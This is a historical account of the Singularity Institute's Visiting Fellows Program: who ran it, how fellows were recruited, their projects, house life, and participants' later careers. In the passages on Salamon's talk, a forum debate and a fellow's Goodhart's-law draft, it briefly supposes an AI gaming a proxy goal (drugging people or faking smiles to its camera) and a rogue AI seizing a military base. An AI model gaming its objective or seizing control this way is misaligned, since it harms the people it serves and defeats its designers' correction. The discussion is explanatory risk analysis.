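# The Singularity Institute's Visiting Fellows Program: who ran it, who took part and what followed

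## The Singularity Institute and the people who ran the program

The Visiting Fellows Program was a residential volunteer scheme of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small Californian nonprofit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. From June 2009 the institute housed and fed volunteers, first in Santa Clara and later in Berkeley, while they worked on the risks of advanced AI. They usually stayed from one week to three months. Anna Salamon, a member of the research staff, ran the program at first, and Jasen Murray was running it by early 2011. The evidence comes mostly from forum posts, participants' recollections and a charity evaluator's interview notes, and tax filings support a few of the dates.

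### The institute in 2008

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology that draws on the institute's own pages and filings. At first they meant to build an AI themselves. Until 2006 the institute's tax filings gave its mission as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", "Friendly" being its word for an AI whose goals are reliably good for people. In 2007 the institute changed the wording to also include fostering a community of researchers. By then it had moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, started an annual public conference called the Singularity Summit, and gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor.

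The institute was still tiny in 2008. Tyler Emerson was its executive director and Yudkowsky its research fellow. Ben Goertzel had the title of director of research, though he worked there only on OpenCog, an open-source AI project. The staff had grown little by February 2011, when Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed Murray and others, who listed four full-time employees and put total expenses at around $500,000 a year.

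### What the institute feared

Salamon summarized the institute's worry at the Singularity Summit in October 2009, a few months after the first fellows arrived. *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, a rough transcript of the talk, records four claims: that intelligence can transform the world, that an intelligence explosion may be sudden, that an uncontrolled one would kill everyone, and that a controlled one could save us. An intelligence explosion here means a feedback loop in which minds clever enough to design better minds do so, and those better minds then do the same.

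She supported the first claim by arguing that intelligence works like leverage. A mind with little physical power can use what it has to gain more, for instance by persuading people to act for it. Past a certain point, she argued, the best way to achieve almost any long-term goal is to build a more intelligent system that shares it. She attributed the suddenness to the nature of software. The first digital mind would be hard to make, but the second would be a copy, and its makers could test changes to it in minutes, while biological evolution needs generations.

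The third claim was the most frightening, and it did not require a malicious machine. A powerful mind rearranges its surroundings to suit its goals, and most arrangements of matter have no living people in them. Some people expected an AI to keep humans as trading partners, but Salamon thought it could probably design better partners out of the same matter. Others suggested that it would ignore humans as humans ignore ants. She replied that people have left less and less alone as they have learned more. Still others hoped that an AI would at least absorb human culture and ideas, but she pointed out that it could scrap and redesign them, much as a programmer scraps obsolete code. She concluded that people had to take control before the explosion, by choosing which mind to build, and compared trying to do so afterwards to steering an atomic bomb that has already gone off.

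These arguments rest on general principles and analogy. Salamon presented them as applying to almost any sort of advanced AI, and said she was not relying on Moore's law or any other forecast of accelerating progress. They gave the institute a reason to hurry and gave volunteers an unusually wide range of work, since she thought useful steps could come from moral psychology as well as theoretical computer science.

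### LessWrong as a source of recruits

Yudkowsky opened LessWrong, a forum on human reasoning, in February 2009, seeding it with the essays he had written for the economist Robin Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias*. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in November 2011, explained the following month why an institute worried about AI had a use for such a forum. Nobody can run a dozen trial intelligence explosions and learn from the failures, he said, so people have to reason past ordinary biases and get the answer right beforehand. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he said the institute also needed a larger community of support and that the essays had produced one.

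LessWrong became a recruiting ground almost at once. In the spring of 2009 the institute posted *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, asking who might want to spend the summer in the Bay Area. The forum had temporarily banned discussion of AI, but the post was exempt because summer was close. On a page about its 2009 accomplishments, quoted by Timelines, the institute called the forum "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and reported that many fellows had first discovered the organisation there.

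Commenting on the December 2009 call for fellows, one LessWrong reader asked why the institute was drawing on a mostly amateur pool when it could approach people at Google, Intel or IBM. Others replied that building a general AI and building a Friendly one were different problems, and that the existing AI projects were working only on the first. This answers the question of which problem to work on, but does less to show that forum readers were the right people to solve it.

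### From summer interns to fellows

The first summer program dates from 2008. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outside review of the institute's tax filings, lists the start of a summer intern program among the milestones for 2008, and two people later wrote on LessWrong that they had been there that summer. Neither mentioned how many interns there were or where they lived. Timelines reports that eleven interns worked on OpenCog that summer with money from Google's Summer of Code, but it lists them in a separate entry, so the institute's own group may have been a different size.

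The summer of 2009 is better documented. That December, in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, Salamon (2009) wrote that 15 LessWrong readers had gathered over the summer in "a big house in Santa Clara". The institute had recruited them as interns, and at least one of them still used that word afterwards. By the following spring, Salamon was treating that summer as the start of the fellows program. In her second call, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), posted in May, she wrote, "We've been rolling since June of 2009, with good success." The June date rests on the organiser's own word, given less than a year later, and the review of the tax filings also puts the program's creation in 2009.

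Although the May call describes the whole period from June 2009 as "rolling", admission became rolling only with the December call. People could then apply at any time and come for whatever stretch suited them and the institute, so the program changed from a summer gathering to a house where people came and went all year.

The program stayed in the Santa Clara house until late 2010. On 9 November Murray, who posted on LessWrong under his first name, invited readers to a last party there on the 13th. In *Bye Bye Benton*, Jasen (2010) wrote that the program was moving to "a larger and more permanent location in Berkeley" and that, although nothing was final, November would be the last month in the old house.

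The institute seems to have taken a while to find a permanent location. A LessWrong reader who hoped to visit in early January 2011 could not find out where the house now was, and another user told them that the program had temporary arrangements. In Karnofsky's notes from February 2011, the institute's people were still "thinking about upgrading our living/working facilities", which suggests that they had not yet found the larger house. A staff member said in 2012 that the institute had rented apartments in downtown Berkeley for the later fellows.

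Murray added a comment to those notes saying that the "current incarnation" of the program was due to finish at the end of March 2011 and that a Rationality Boot Camp was planned for June. The title of visiting fellow stayed in use after March, at least in conversation. Muehlhauser moved to the Bay Area in April 2011 and later called himself a former "unpaid Visiting Fellow", though he also called the same position an internship. He may have been using the older name for a similar arrangement, or a few people may have stayed on under that name.

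The dates 2008–2010 are therefore only roughly right for the program. They include the interns of 2008, who came a year before the program began, and leave out the last winter in Berkeley.

### From Salamon to Murray

Salamon organised the program from the beginning. In the spring of 2009 she did the first screening of would-be interns. She wrote the calls for applications in December 2009 and May 2010, and in both she asked applicants to write to her. In 2012, a commenter with close knowledge of the institute recalled the time "when Anna was managing the fellows program" and remembered her working through beginners' guides to management and productivity. The comment was written two or three years later, but it fits the posts from the time.

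Murray was already promoting the institute's ideas in February 2010, when he gave a talk on Friendly AI in New York. His LessWrong posts about the fellows' house began that September, when he invited readers to a meetup there. He then asked for people with unusual skills to come and teach the fellows. The announcement of the move followed in November. When the visitor of January 2011 asked about the house, they were told to contact Murray. The next month Karnofsky wrote in his notes that "Jasen Murray is running the Fellows program", the earliest explicit statement of his role among these sources.

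A small change in the December 2009 call also suggests a handover. Thomas McCabe, who had worked with Salamon on a forecasting tool for the institute, copied the text to the SL4 mailing list on 1 December, about a day after it first appeared. In that copy, Salamon asks people to send applications to her own address. The version now on LessWrong still has her signature, but the address is Murray's. Both addresses use a web domain that the institute adopted only in 2013, so somebody must have updated the domain in both places afterwards. That update would not have changed the name in the address, so at some point someone also redirected the applications from Salamon to Murray.

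The date of that edit is unknown. The online version has a note dated 25 March 2010 inviting applications for the summer, so someone revised the post at least once, but the address could have changed then or later. March seems too early for a complete handover, because Salamon was still asking for applications herself in the second call, in May. Given that and Murray's posts from September onwards, the handover most likely happened in the summer or early autumn of 2010. Salamon and Murray may well have shared the work for a while, and the address shows only who received the applications, not who ran the house from day to day. Murray's formal title and starting date are unknown.

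Salamon stayed at the institute. In February 2011 she was one of its four full-time employees and was working with Carl Shulman, another researcher there, to get the institute's ideas into academic publications. Murray was not one of the four. According to Karnofsky's notes, he received room, board and a monthly stipend. In December 2011, Muehlhauser told LessWrong readers that Murray had resigned at the end of the summer to pursue a business opportunity.

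### Vassar, Willey and Yudkowsky

Michael Vassar was president of the institute throughout the program's life. He came from an online music licensing firm and succeeded Emerson in early 2009, announcing the change on 16 February in MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009) (the text now uses the institute's later name). He wrote that volunteers and aspiring researchers should contact him from then on, and he promised to recruit research fellows and increase the institute's research output. The program fits that agenda, but the surviving documents do not show him managing it, and within a few months applicants were writing to Salamon. Fellows evidently met him, since one visitor mentioned him while praising the conversation at the house. By February 2011 his own project was a proposed panel of experts to sort out confusing scientific literatures, such as the one on nutrition. He kept the title of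 president after Muehlhauser took over running the institute, but he no longer drew a salary.

Amy Willey's work was administrative. She arrived as an intern in September 2009 and that November uncovered a theft from the institute, which the institute reported as $118,803 in its tax filing. According to Timelines, the institute made her chief compliance officer in December partly because of this discovery, and she became chief operating officer in April 2010. In early 2011 she and Murray corrected Karnofsky's notes before publication. She was a senior officer of the institute for most of the program, but no source records her choosing fellows or directing their work.

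Yudkowsky was the institute's best-known figure, and many fellows came from the forum he had started, but he seems to have had no part in running the program. A participant who spent two weeks at the house wrote on LessWrong that "Eliezer is uninvolved with the Visiting Fellows program" and doubted that Yudkowsky had even known of the visit. Two weeks is a short time from which to judge, but a comment under *SIAI—An Examination* gives some support. After a reader worried that the theft pointed to lax security around sensitive research, another commenter replied that Yudkowsky's AI work with Marcello Herreshoff was a separate "box" from the Summit and the fellows program. Yudkowsky did not avoid the house altogether, since Murray's meetup of September 2010 was in his honour and readers were invited to meet him. By the following February he was turning his LessWrong essays into two books.

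## How fellows were chosen and what they did in the house

In the December 2009 call for applications, Salamon asked prospective visiting fellows to send an email explaining why they were interested, what skills they would bring and what evidence they had of those skills. They could also suggest projects. She called the process "fairly informal". The institute would read the first email and then decide whether to ask for more. The institute covered room, board and, for those who needed it, airfare, but at that point it paid no stipend.

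### What the two calls asked for

Salamon set three requirements in December. Fellows had to be good at getting things done, seriously aspire to rationality, and be passionate about reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. She also listed 14 optional traits. A few were academic, such as "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy" or a record of publishing papers. More were practical, including management experience, a legal background, web design and reliability with mundane tasks. The last was cognitive diversity, by which she meant differing from the typical LessWrong reader in a way that might help a person notice what the others missed.

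Salamon also encouraged people who doubted themselves to apply. She wrote that more than one brilliant person had never contacted the institute for fear of not being good enough, and that this kind of timidity "destroys the world, by failing to save it". She considered losing a capable applicant much worse than having to read an extra application. She also invited people to write if they could only help later or in some other role. When an 18-year-old who had dropped out of high school asked in the comments which skills to develop, Salamon replied that people seemed to make much better decisions about reducing existential risk when they talked them over with others, and asked for an email.

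The second call, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, came out in May 2010. Salamon began by describing the institute's task as averting human extinction. She argued that so few people were working on it that one more person could plausibly "tip the balance". The call dropped the separate list of requirements. Concern about existential risk was now one item among several, and applicants did not need all of them. The list began with start-up experience, or a talent for walking into "an unstructured environment" and creating useful projects there, followed by skill at building communities and "an open heart". The call no longer mentioned management, law or web design, and a link to the institute's project page replaced the list of sample projects.

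By May, Salamon had run the house for most of a year, and the new emphasis on starting one's own projects may reflect what she had learned about who did well there. She also now stated how long people could stay, which one reader had to ask about in December.

Several readers publicly commented "email sent" under the May call, and others voted the comments up. One of them explained that people online tend to speak up when they disagree and stay silent when they agree, so visible support corrected a false impression. Another reader, who had taught high school students, doubted one of the listed traits, a tendency to win math competitions. This reader said that students who were good at competitions and little else often tackled only the problems they were confident of solving.

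### Objections in the comments

Some readers blamed the institute for the timidity. One commented on the December call that an earlier document about who could work on Friendly AI had given the impression that only "the cool kids" could take part. The same reader conceded that Yudkowsky had some reason to write that way, because he constantly met people who thought the problem was easy. A second reader mocked the document for spending several pages warning that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, then adding that they would probably work in Java.

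Former interns responded to this worry indirectly by describing their own. A Swedish software developer who had spent five weeks of vacation at the house in 2009 had feared not being talented enough to contribute, but reported that this had not come true. Another had gone "after some doubts" about ability and was back as a volunteer. Both had been admitted, so their experience is little evidence of how the institute treated people it turned down.

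The complaint about recruiting from a forum of amateurs led to a longer argument. A commenter who, judging by the replies, was Yudkowsky said that it was futile to start writing code for an AI before knowing which code to write, so professional programmers would not help yet. Writing up his mathematical ideas for publication was a lower priority for him than his book on rationality. Another commenter thought he had the order wrong, because good technical papers would do more than such a book to attract the one-in-a-million people he wanted. The commenter added that outsiders who cannot judge the work themselves have little to go on except status. This is a fair point about recruitment even if Yudkowsky was right about the code.

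In May a reader asked for a defence of the claim about averting extinction. The reader wanted to know what justified the institute's confidence that it could improve the future, and that this would do more good than spending the same resources on present needs. The main reply was that nobody could guarantee success, but that everyone else in AI treated the danger as a side issue, and that a good outcome would be blind luck unless someone took responsibility for it.

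The critic admitted misunderstanding the institute's aims but was still not persuaded, and gave an example of how its work could backfire. If its warnings led to regulation that prevented any early accident, people might grow complacent and allow a much larger one, whereas an early "AI Chernobyl" would have pushed governments to act. Someone asked what kind of rogue AI could do enough damage to alarm governments without wiping out humanity. The critic's side suggested one that seized an isolated military base and underestimated a general's willingness to bomb it. Opponents thought an AI clever enough to seize a base would have copied itself elsewhere first.

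Salamon had made a more careful version of the argument in person. In 2010 Kaj Sotala, then a fellow, interviewed Mike Blume for his online diary (*Travel diary, days 38-47*). Blume had been a physics graduate student when Salamon came to Santa Barbara for a LessWrong meetup the year before. The day after the meetup, she told Blume that billions of lives were at stake, so a person with a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the difference did as much good as someone sure to save millions. Blume asked his department for a leave of absence and moved to Santa Clara. The multiplication is correct, since a thousandth of seven billion is seven million. But the conclusion depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, and on the chance of doing harm being smaller than the chance of doing good. The defenders in the May thread argued that the problem was neglected, but they didn't estimate how much one more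 volunteer would change.

### The projects

Salamon's December list of sample projects began with research on decision theory and "anthropic inference". Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Anthropic inference concerns what people can infer from their own existence as observers. The subjects overlap in puzzles about copies, such as what odds someone should give to being the original after a machine has duplicated them. One commenter who had come to decision theory through such puzzles said it mattered to the institute because nobody could hope to prove that an AI was Friendly without a well-defined decision theory for it. Salamon described this research as covering the "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI", so she evidently thought other aspects were unsuitable for visitors.

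She also wanted academic papers that would start new literatures. Her suggested questions included how quickly an AI might improve itself, the economics of AI software engineering, and what share of the goal systems that could easily arise would be foreign to human values. To reach a wider public, fellows could plan a popular book, make videos, write LessWrong posts or improve the forum's wiki. One visitor wrote a post and a wiki entry during a two-week stay and credited being around people who thought writing for LessWrong was worthwhile.

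Salamon told applicants in May that fellows would also help with that year's Singularity Summit, in San Francisco on 14 and 15 August. The Swedish developer had worked on the Summit website the summer before, as well as on papers with Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton.

Fellows could move between tasks until they found one that suited them. Blume told Kaj that he had first helped with the mathematical modelling for an economics paper, then decided that others were much more productive at writing papers. He liked computers, so he took on technical support. He set up a private copy of the LessWrong software where the group could discuss its projects, and a network connection for people working elsewhere.

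### How The Uncertain Future made a forecast

The forecasting website on Salamon's list, The Uncertain Future, was older than the fellows program. Its developers did most of the work at the institute in the summer of 2008, according to the Singularity Institute's *Uncertain Future*, a note that accompanies the source code. The note lists Blume as a developer, but he says he arrived in 2009, so it probably credits some later contributors too. The institute announced the release on 12 December 2009, less than two weeks after Salamon invited fellows to help edit and publicize the site.

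The site was a response to a habit its makers saw in predictions about AI. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, complained that the best-known futurists each told a single story about the future, and they cited psychological research showing that even experts place too much confidence in scenarios they can easily picture. The site asked people for a range of possibilities instead, and it split one big question, when human-level AI would arrive, into smaller ones. The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* sets out four parts, and The Uncertain Future's *Uncertain Future Math* gives the order of the calculations. A forecast went roughly like this:

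1. The user gave a probability that human-level AI is possible in principle on non-biological hardware.
2. The user estimated how long it would take if life went on as usual. One route was to copy the brain in software. For this the user entered separate estimates of how long Moore's law would last (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years) and how much computing power a model of the brain would need. The program calculated the probability of AI by this route, and then of AI by any route, including a design based on a theory of intelligence.
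3. The user estimated the risk of a nuclear war or other catastrophe that would interrupt research.
4. The user considered whether methods of boosting human intelligence might speed research up, and the program recalculated the probability of AI to take them into account.
5. The program showed the resulting spread of probability over future dates, and also calculated the chance of a disruption to civilization.

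In a made-up example, a user thinks there is an 80% chance that human-level AI is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2050. If nothing interferes, the chance of AI by 2050 is then 40%. A 10% chance that a catastrophe stops the research first lowers this to 36%, and the prospect of cleverer researchers raises it again. The program itself used probability distributions instead of single numbers. Users drew these with a point-and-click tool, and the program combined them in a Bayes net, a model of how uncertain factors affect one another.

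One exotic boosting method was iterated embryo selection, which The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains at length. In this hypothetical technique, scientists would turn embryonic stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine them, select the fertilized eggs with the most desired genes and repeat the process. They would not have to wait 16 to 18 years for each generation to grow up.

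Splitting the question up let a user who knew nothing about nuclear war adopt the expert opinions shown beside that question and concentrate on the others. Two people who disagreed about AI could find the estimate behind their disagreement. Rayhawk and colleagues also reported that many users found they had given less than half of their total probability to the future they thought of as the main one.

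Nobody has data on a technology that does not exist, but the site's makers argued that people judge such probabilities anyway. Someone crossing a road looks out for cars and not for falling anvils, without ever having counted anvils. The makers treated a probability as a betting rate, meaning how much a person would risk losing for a given gain. Their argument shows that rough estimates are unavoidable, but it does not make them accurate. They warned users that people are usually overconfident and should widen their ranges. The Uncertain Future also warned about anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen, which the expert opinions beside each question could have caused.

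Users also could not change the model's assumptions about which factors influenced which, only its numbers. Rayhawk and colleagues called it an early trial with many simplifications and hoped to build a platform that other people could add parts to. The model was useful mainly for showing people what their own beliefs implied.

### Living in the house

Kaj arrived in early April 2010, and the interview with Blume took place about six weeks into his stay. Blume found living with so many people surprisingly easy. One person could cook a pot of food for ten, and someone else would make dinner on other nights. Sometimes people left a mess or nobody washed the dishes. When Blume first came, there was one car, a manual that only Salamon could drive, so he learned to drive and got his licence at 24.

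People talked at all hours, and another resident praised the library. Fellows also played games, took trips to San Francisco and did exercises meant to train their reasoning. Yudkowsky came one Monday to see whether he could write his rationality book faster with people watching and giving feedback. He wrote some of it there, and at a later session at his own home, with Kaj there to keep him company, he beat his previous record for words written in a day.

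Fellows did not have much of a timetable. Kaj wrote that they were "basically being free to do whatever they want", and that he and some others had found this hard to adapt to, though he had come to prefer it. That spring the house began using a points system. Blume, who had not used it himself, explained that it let people choose their own projects while giving them a rough guide to which were most valuable. Kaj promised his readers a fuller explanation, but it is not known how many points a given task earned, who set the values or whether the points could be exchanged for anything. Blume's short description suggests that the system was a compromise that let the organisers signal their priorities without assigning anyone a job.

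### What the program was for

In December, Salamon invited people to join the institute's projects, learn and plan together, and "consider long term life paths". In May she shortened these purposes to learning, teaching and collaborating. By her account, then, a fellow could use the time well without finishing a project.

Blume told Kaj that the program's main purpose, ahead of its projects, was to make fellows more capable, more rational and more aware of how hard the problem of existential risk is. He agreed with Vassar's comparison of the house to a university. He thought every strategy open to them meant delegating the problem. Yudkowsky wanted to delegate it to a mind smarter than any human, which people would have to build first. The alternative was to delegate it to a large, connected community of capable people, who would keep working on it and think of solutions nobody had thought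 of yet. He said the program should "seed that community" and was largely doing so.

He was speaking as a long-term resident to another resident, and Kaj linked to the diary under the May call, where potential applicants would see it. But Blume thought the program had not finished working out its methods. He wanted better ways to pass on knowledge and to help people become disciplined and productive, which he was still struggling to do himself.

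## Who took part and what they did afterwards

When Salamon posted *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* in May 2010, she linked to biographies of the 2009 summer fellows. Kaj quoted Mike Blume's entry in his own diary. It described Blume as a doctoral student in experimental particle physics at the University of California at Santa Barbara, with a physics degree from Irvine. The names of most other participants appear only in passing, in interviews, forum comments and notes about staff. Some of these people later looked for well-paid work so that they could fund others. A few wrote papers, and at least two later worked professionally on AI risk.

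### Fellows who planned to fund others

Blume had gone into physics because he loved knowledge for its own sake, an ideal he still admired when Kaj interviewed him in 2010. A roommate recommended the webcomic *XKCD*, which led him to the link-sharing site Reddit, where people were posting Yudkowsky's essays. He said the essays on self-deception were uncomfortable to read because they made him realize he was avoiding a question about religion whose answer he already knew. He started posting on LessWrong, mostly with questions, such as how to raise rational children, and became a fairly highly ranked author there. Salamon and her colleague Steve Rayhawk later passed through Santa Barbara and held the meetup that preceded her talk with him.

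He told Kaj that his first task at the house was to become better at getting things done, and he credited Salamon and Rolf Nelson, who was building a startup, with helping him. In the summer of 2009 he worked on the economics paper with Steven Kaas and Andrew Hay. By the spring of 2010 he was handing over the house's computer systems to Louie Helm and looking for a programming job. He thought a steady job would let him pay for food and housing for two or three full-time interns.

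To get experience, Blume was working as an intern on Nelson's startup, Honest AI. Its website was to show excerpts from newspaper reviews of popular science books, highlighting the most persuasive ones for and against. Blume said Amazon quoted only the favourable reviews. Nelson wrote the software that gathered the reviews, and Blume built the web pages. They hoped that showing people good arguments would make them more rational, an aim that overlapped with the institute's.

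Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, later called this kind of plan "earning to give". It makes sense if the people a donor supports do more good than the donor could do directly. Blume had some evidence for that, since he had tried writing papers and had seen someone else do it better. But the interview took place before he had found the job, so it records his intentions, not how many interns he ended up supporting.

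The Swedish software developer from the summer of 2009 did something similar. He later returned and looked for a job in the Bay Area so he could donate. The participant who spent two weeks at the house in 2010 intended to succeed in whatever field they most enjoyed and donate some of their earnings to reducing existential risk. They had changed some of their beliefs about AI during the visit and now felt "in the network", which they expected would make it easier to contribute in other ways.

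For these three, the program's effect would show up mainly as donations. All three were describing plans, and two did so publicly to possible applicants.

### A month at the house and a paper on Goodhart's law

One fellow who stayed for a month later wrote a question-and-answer account of it on a personal website. The account gives no year, but the fellow helped prepare for that summer's Singularity Summit, and the only summer Summit during the program was in August 2010. The fellow called the institute a "startup think-tank" and spent much of the time on whatever needed doing that day, including teaching someone to program in C, working on a National Science Foundation grant application, and proofreading.

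The author also wrote a rough draft of a paper that applied Goodhart's law to AI. The law, which comes from economics, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone tries to use it to control something. In the author's example, a central bank notices a strong correlation between inflation and unemployment, but the correlation disappears when the bank deliberately raises inflation to reduce unemployment. The usual explanation is that firms and workers come to expect the higher inflation and adjust prices and wages to it, so it no longer encourages hiring.

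The draft argued that a variant of the same law applies to AIs, and applies more strongly as they become more powerful. Suppose designers want an AI to make people happy and tell it to maximize the number of smiles it sees. While the AI can do little more than tell jokes, smiles are a reasonable guide to happiness. A more capable AI could drug people or show its own camera a picture of a smiling crowd. Smiles track happiness only over the range of actions that people normally take, and a powerful AI can go far outside that range. A measure that works well in early tests may therefore fail later, when the system is harder to correct.

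The author had arrived mostly as an outsider to AI and listed two main lessons from the month. The first was the importance of AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent, which the author came to regard as a fundamental advance in the theory of AI. The second was that climate models suggested even a small nuclear war, such as one between India and Pakistan, might ruin agriculture worldwide for more than a decade. The author wanted the models' code to be open so that others could check this.

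### Katja Grace and the Great Filter

Katja Grace's early work was on anthropic inference, one of the subjects on Salamon's list of sample projects. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Katja Grace*, a biography from her time as a student at the Australian National University, she had already been a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute and at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. The biography gives no dates. A commenter on her 2010 LessWrong post about her thesis, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, also called her a visiting fellow of the Singularity Institute, so her stay there was probably in or before 2010.

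The thesis was about Robin Hanson's idea of the Great Filter. There are a great many planets, but nobody has seen any sign of alien civilizations, so at least one step from lifeless matter to a civilization that spreads through space must be very unlikely. If that step is in the past, such as the origin of life, humanity has been lucky. If it is still to come, most civilizations at our stage die out or never spread through space.

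Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, applied three competing principles to this model to find out what each implied about the risk of human extinction. One of them, the self-indication assumption, favours theories on which more observers in our situation exist. Some made-up numbers show how it works:

- If the filter is mostly behind us, one planet in a million reaches our stage, and one in a thousand of those goes on to colonise space.
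- If the filter is mostly ahead, one planet in a thousand reaches our stage, and one in a million of those goes on.

Under both theories, one planet in a billion produces a civilization that colonises space, so an empty sky fits both equally well. Under the second theory, though, there are a thousand times as many civilizations at our stage. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely and accepted the self-indication assumption would now have to favour the second by a thousand to one.

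The second principle, full non-indexical conditioning, is based on the probability that somebody with exactly our memories and evidence exists anywhere. This is also higher if many civilizations reach our stage, so the principle supports the same conclusion. Under the third, the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all observers. Civilizations that spread through space would have enormous populations, so if they were common, a random observer would probably live in one. Since we do not, they are probably rare. Grace found that this principle gave different results for some values of the model's parameters, while the other two reliably implied that people had underestimated the risk of extinction.

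Grace acknowledged that at most one of the principles could be correct, but argued in the LessWrong post that people should revise their expectations anyway if something like one of the three was likely to be right. One reader replied that the first two principles, which count more observers in a theory's favour, would also support a long series of earlier civilizations in our own solar system, and hence "dinos on the moon". This is a serious objection, and Grace's conclusion is weaker without those two principles because the third gives mixed results. Another reader could not follow the mathematics but took the argument seriously partly because Grace was a visiting fellow, which shows that the title gave her some credibility on the forum.

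Grace has stayed in the field. On her website, *Katja Grace*, she described herself in August 2026 as a researcher on the future impacts of AI. She co-founded AI Impacts, a project that studies questions relevant to forecasting AI, and *Time* magazine has listed her among the 100 most influential people in AI. She still lists anthropic reasoning among her subjects.

### Kaj's papers after the diary

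Kaj's 2010 travel diary was partly about events at the house and partly, as he put it, musings about his life and what he wanted to do after the program. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that the institute had hired him as a full-time research fellow, working from Helsinki. He had already co-authored two papers for it that year, one on the advantages of AIs and other digital minds, including uploads (human minds copied into software), and one on how uploading might lead to group minds.

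He had also analysed predictions about AI with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, using 257 from a larger set that other Singularity Institute researchers had compiled. They wanted to test the "Maes-Garreau law", the writer Kevin Kelly's name for a supposed tendency to predict that a longed-for technology will arrive just within one's own lifetime. If people had this tendency, older forecasters should expect AI sooner than younger ones do. They found no strong relation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait. More than a third of the forecasters put AI 16 to 25 years away, whatever their age.

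The result removes one reason to distrust AI forecasts, but it does not make them more reliable. Forecasters who agree that AI is about two decades away may be choosing a date close enough to interest people but too distant for anyone to check soon.

The newsletter also reported that the institute's researchers had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming in 2012 than in all earlier years combined, so the increase came after the fellows program had ended. Muehlhauser thanked researchers including Kaj and Helm, who had both been around the house in 2010, and Carl Shulman, who had written papers with summer fellows in 2009, for their recent work. He also thanked Daniel Dewey, whom the newsletter does not connect with the program.

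### The last fellows in Berkeley

By February 2011 the fellows were working on more theoretical questions. Karnofsky wrote in his notes that they were modelling friendliness and thinking about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle about missing aliens that the Great Filter is meant to explain. Murray added that they were studying ways to increase human intelligence and trying to formalize and revise updateless decision theory.

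Under this theory, an agent follows the plan that looked best before it learned anything about its situation, even if the next step now looks like a loss. In a standard example, a stranger who can predict people's choices perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the stranger asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the stranger pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. Under most decision theories, an agent who sees tails should keep the money, since paying can no longer gain anything. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss, being willing to pay was worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100).

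The puzzle bears on how to build something that can keep modifying its own source code while its overall goal stays constant, a question the institute's people put to Karnofsky. A machine that expected such a bet would have a reason to rewrite itself beforehand into one that pays. If its designers had given it a theory that recommends refusing, the rewrite would mean replacing that theory, and they could no longer rely on what they had proved about the machine.

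Peter de Blanc and Rayhawk were somewhere between fellows and staff. They received a stipend in addition to room and board, and Karnofsky called de Blanc a research fellow in his notes. Both had been surveying the literature on general AI and were now preparing demonstrations for a conference on the subject, to which de Blanc had submitted a paper.

De Blanc came across the institute's work in 2003, long before the program began, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*. In an article for the foundation, he compared the board game Go with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. He wrote that someone could in principle build a mind inside Life, but that Life, unlike Go, has no goal. He asked whether physics has a goal, meaning a morality that exists independently of anybody. If it doesn't, the designers of an AI have to supply the goal themselves.

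### The people known to have been involved

The table starts in 2009 because the two people who mentioned being there in 2008 didn't describe their work. It includes some people who worked with fellows but may not have been fellows themselves.

| Person | Status and dates | Work there | Later role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Blume | Summer fellow 2009, stayed into 2010 | Economics paper, computer systems | Seeking a software job in 2010 | Kaj |
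| Swedish software developer | Summer fellow 2009, five weeks | Summit website, forecasting site, papers | Sought a Bay Area job in order to donate | Own account |
| Kaj Sotala | Fellow from April 2010 | Diary | Research fellow at the institute from 2012 | *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*; Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Author of the Goodhart draft | Fellow for a month, summer 2010 | Draft paper, Summit, proofreading | Not stated | Own account |
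| Katja Grace | Fellow, probably in or before 2010 | Not stated | Co-founder of AI Impacts, AI researcher in 2026 | Lifeboat Foundation; Grace |
| Two-week visitor | Short visitor, 2010 | LessWrong post and wiki entry | Planned to donate | Own account |
| Anna Salamon | Staff | Ran the program at first | Still doing research for the institute in 2012 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Jasen Murray | Received room, board and a stipend, 2011 | Ran the program later | Left for a business opportunity in 2011 | Karnofsky; Muehlhauser |
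| Carl Shulman | Researcher at the institute | Papers with summer fellows | Still doing research for the institute in 2012 | A fellow's account; Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Peter de Blanc, Steve Rayhawk | Received room, board and a stipend, 2011 | Literature survey, conference demonstrations | Not stated | Karnofsky |
| Louie Helm | Unclear, spring 2010 | Computer systems | Doing research for the institute in 2012 | Kaj; Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
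| Steven Kaas, Andrew Hay | Unclear, summer 2009 | Economics paper | Not stated | Kaj |
| Nick Tarleton | Unclear, 2009 and 2010 | Papers with a summer fellow | Not stated | Two participants' accounts |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Intern from April 2011, after the program's planned end | Not stated | Executive director, 2011–2015 | Timelines |

### How much credit the program deserves

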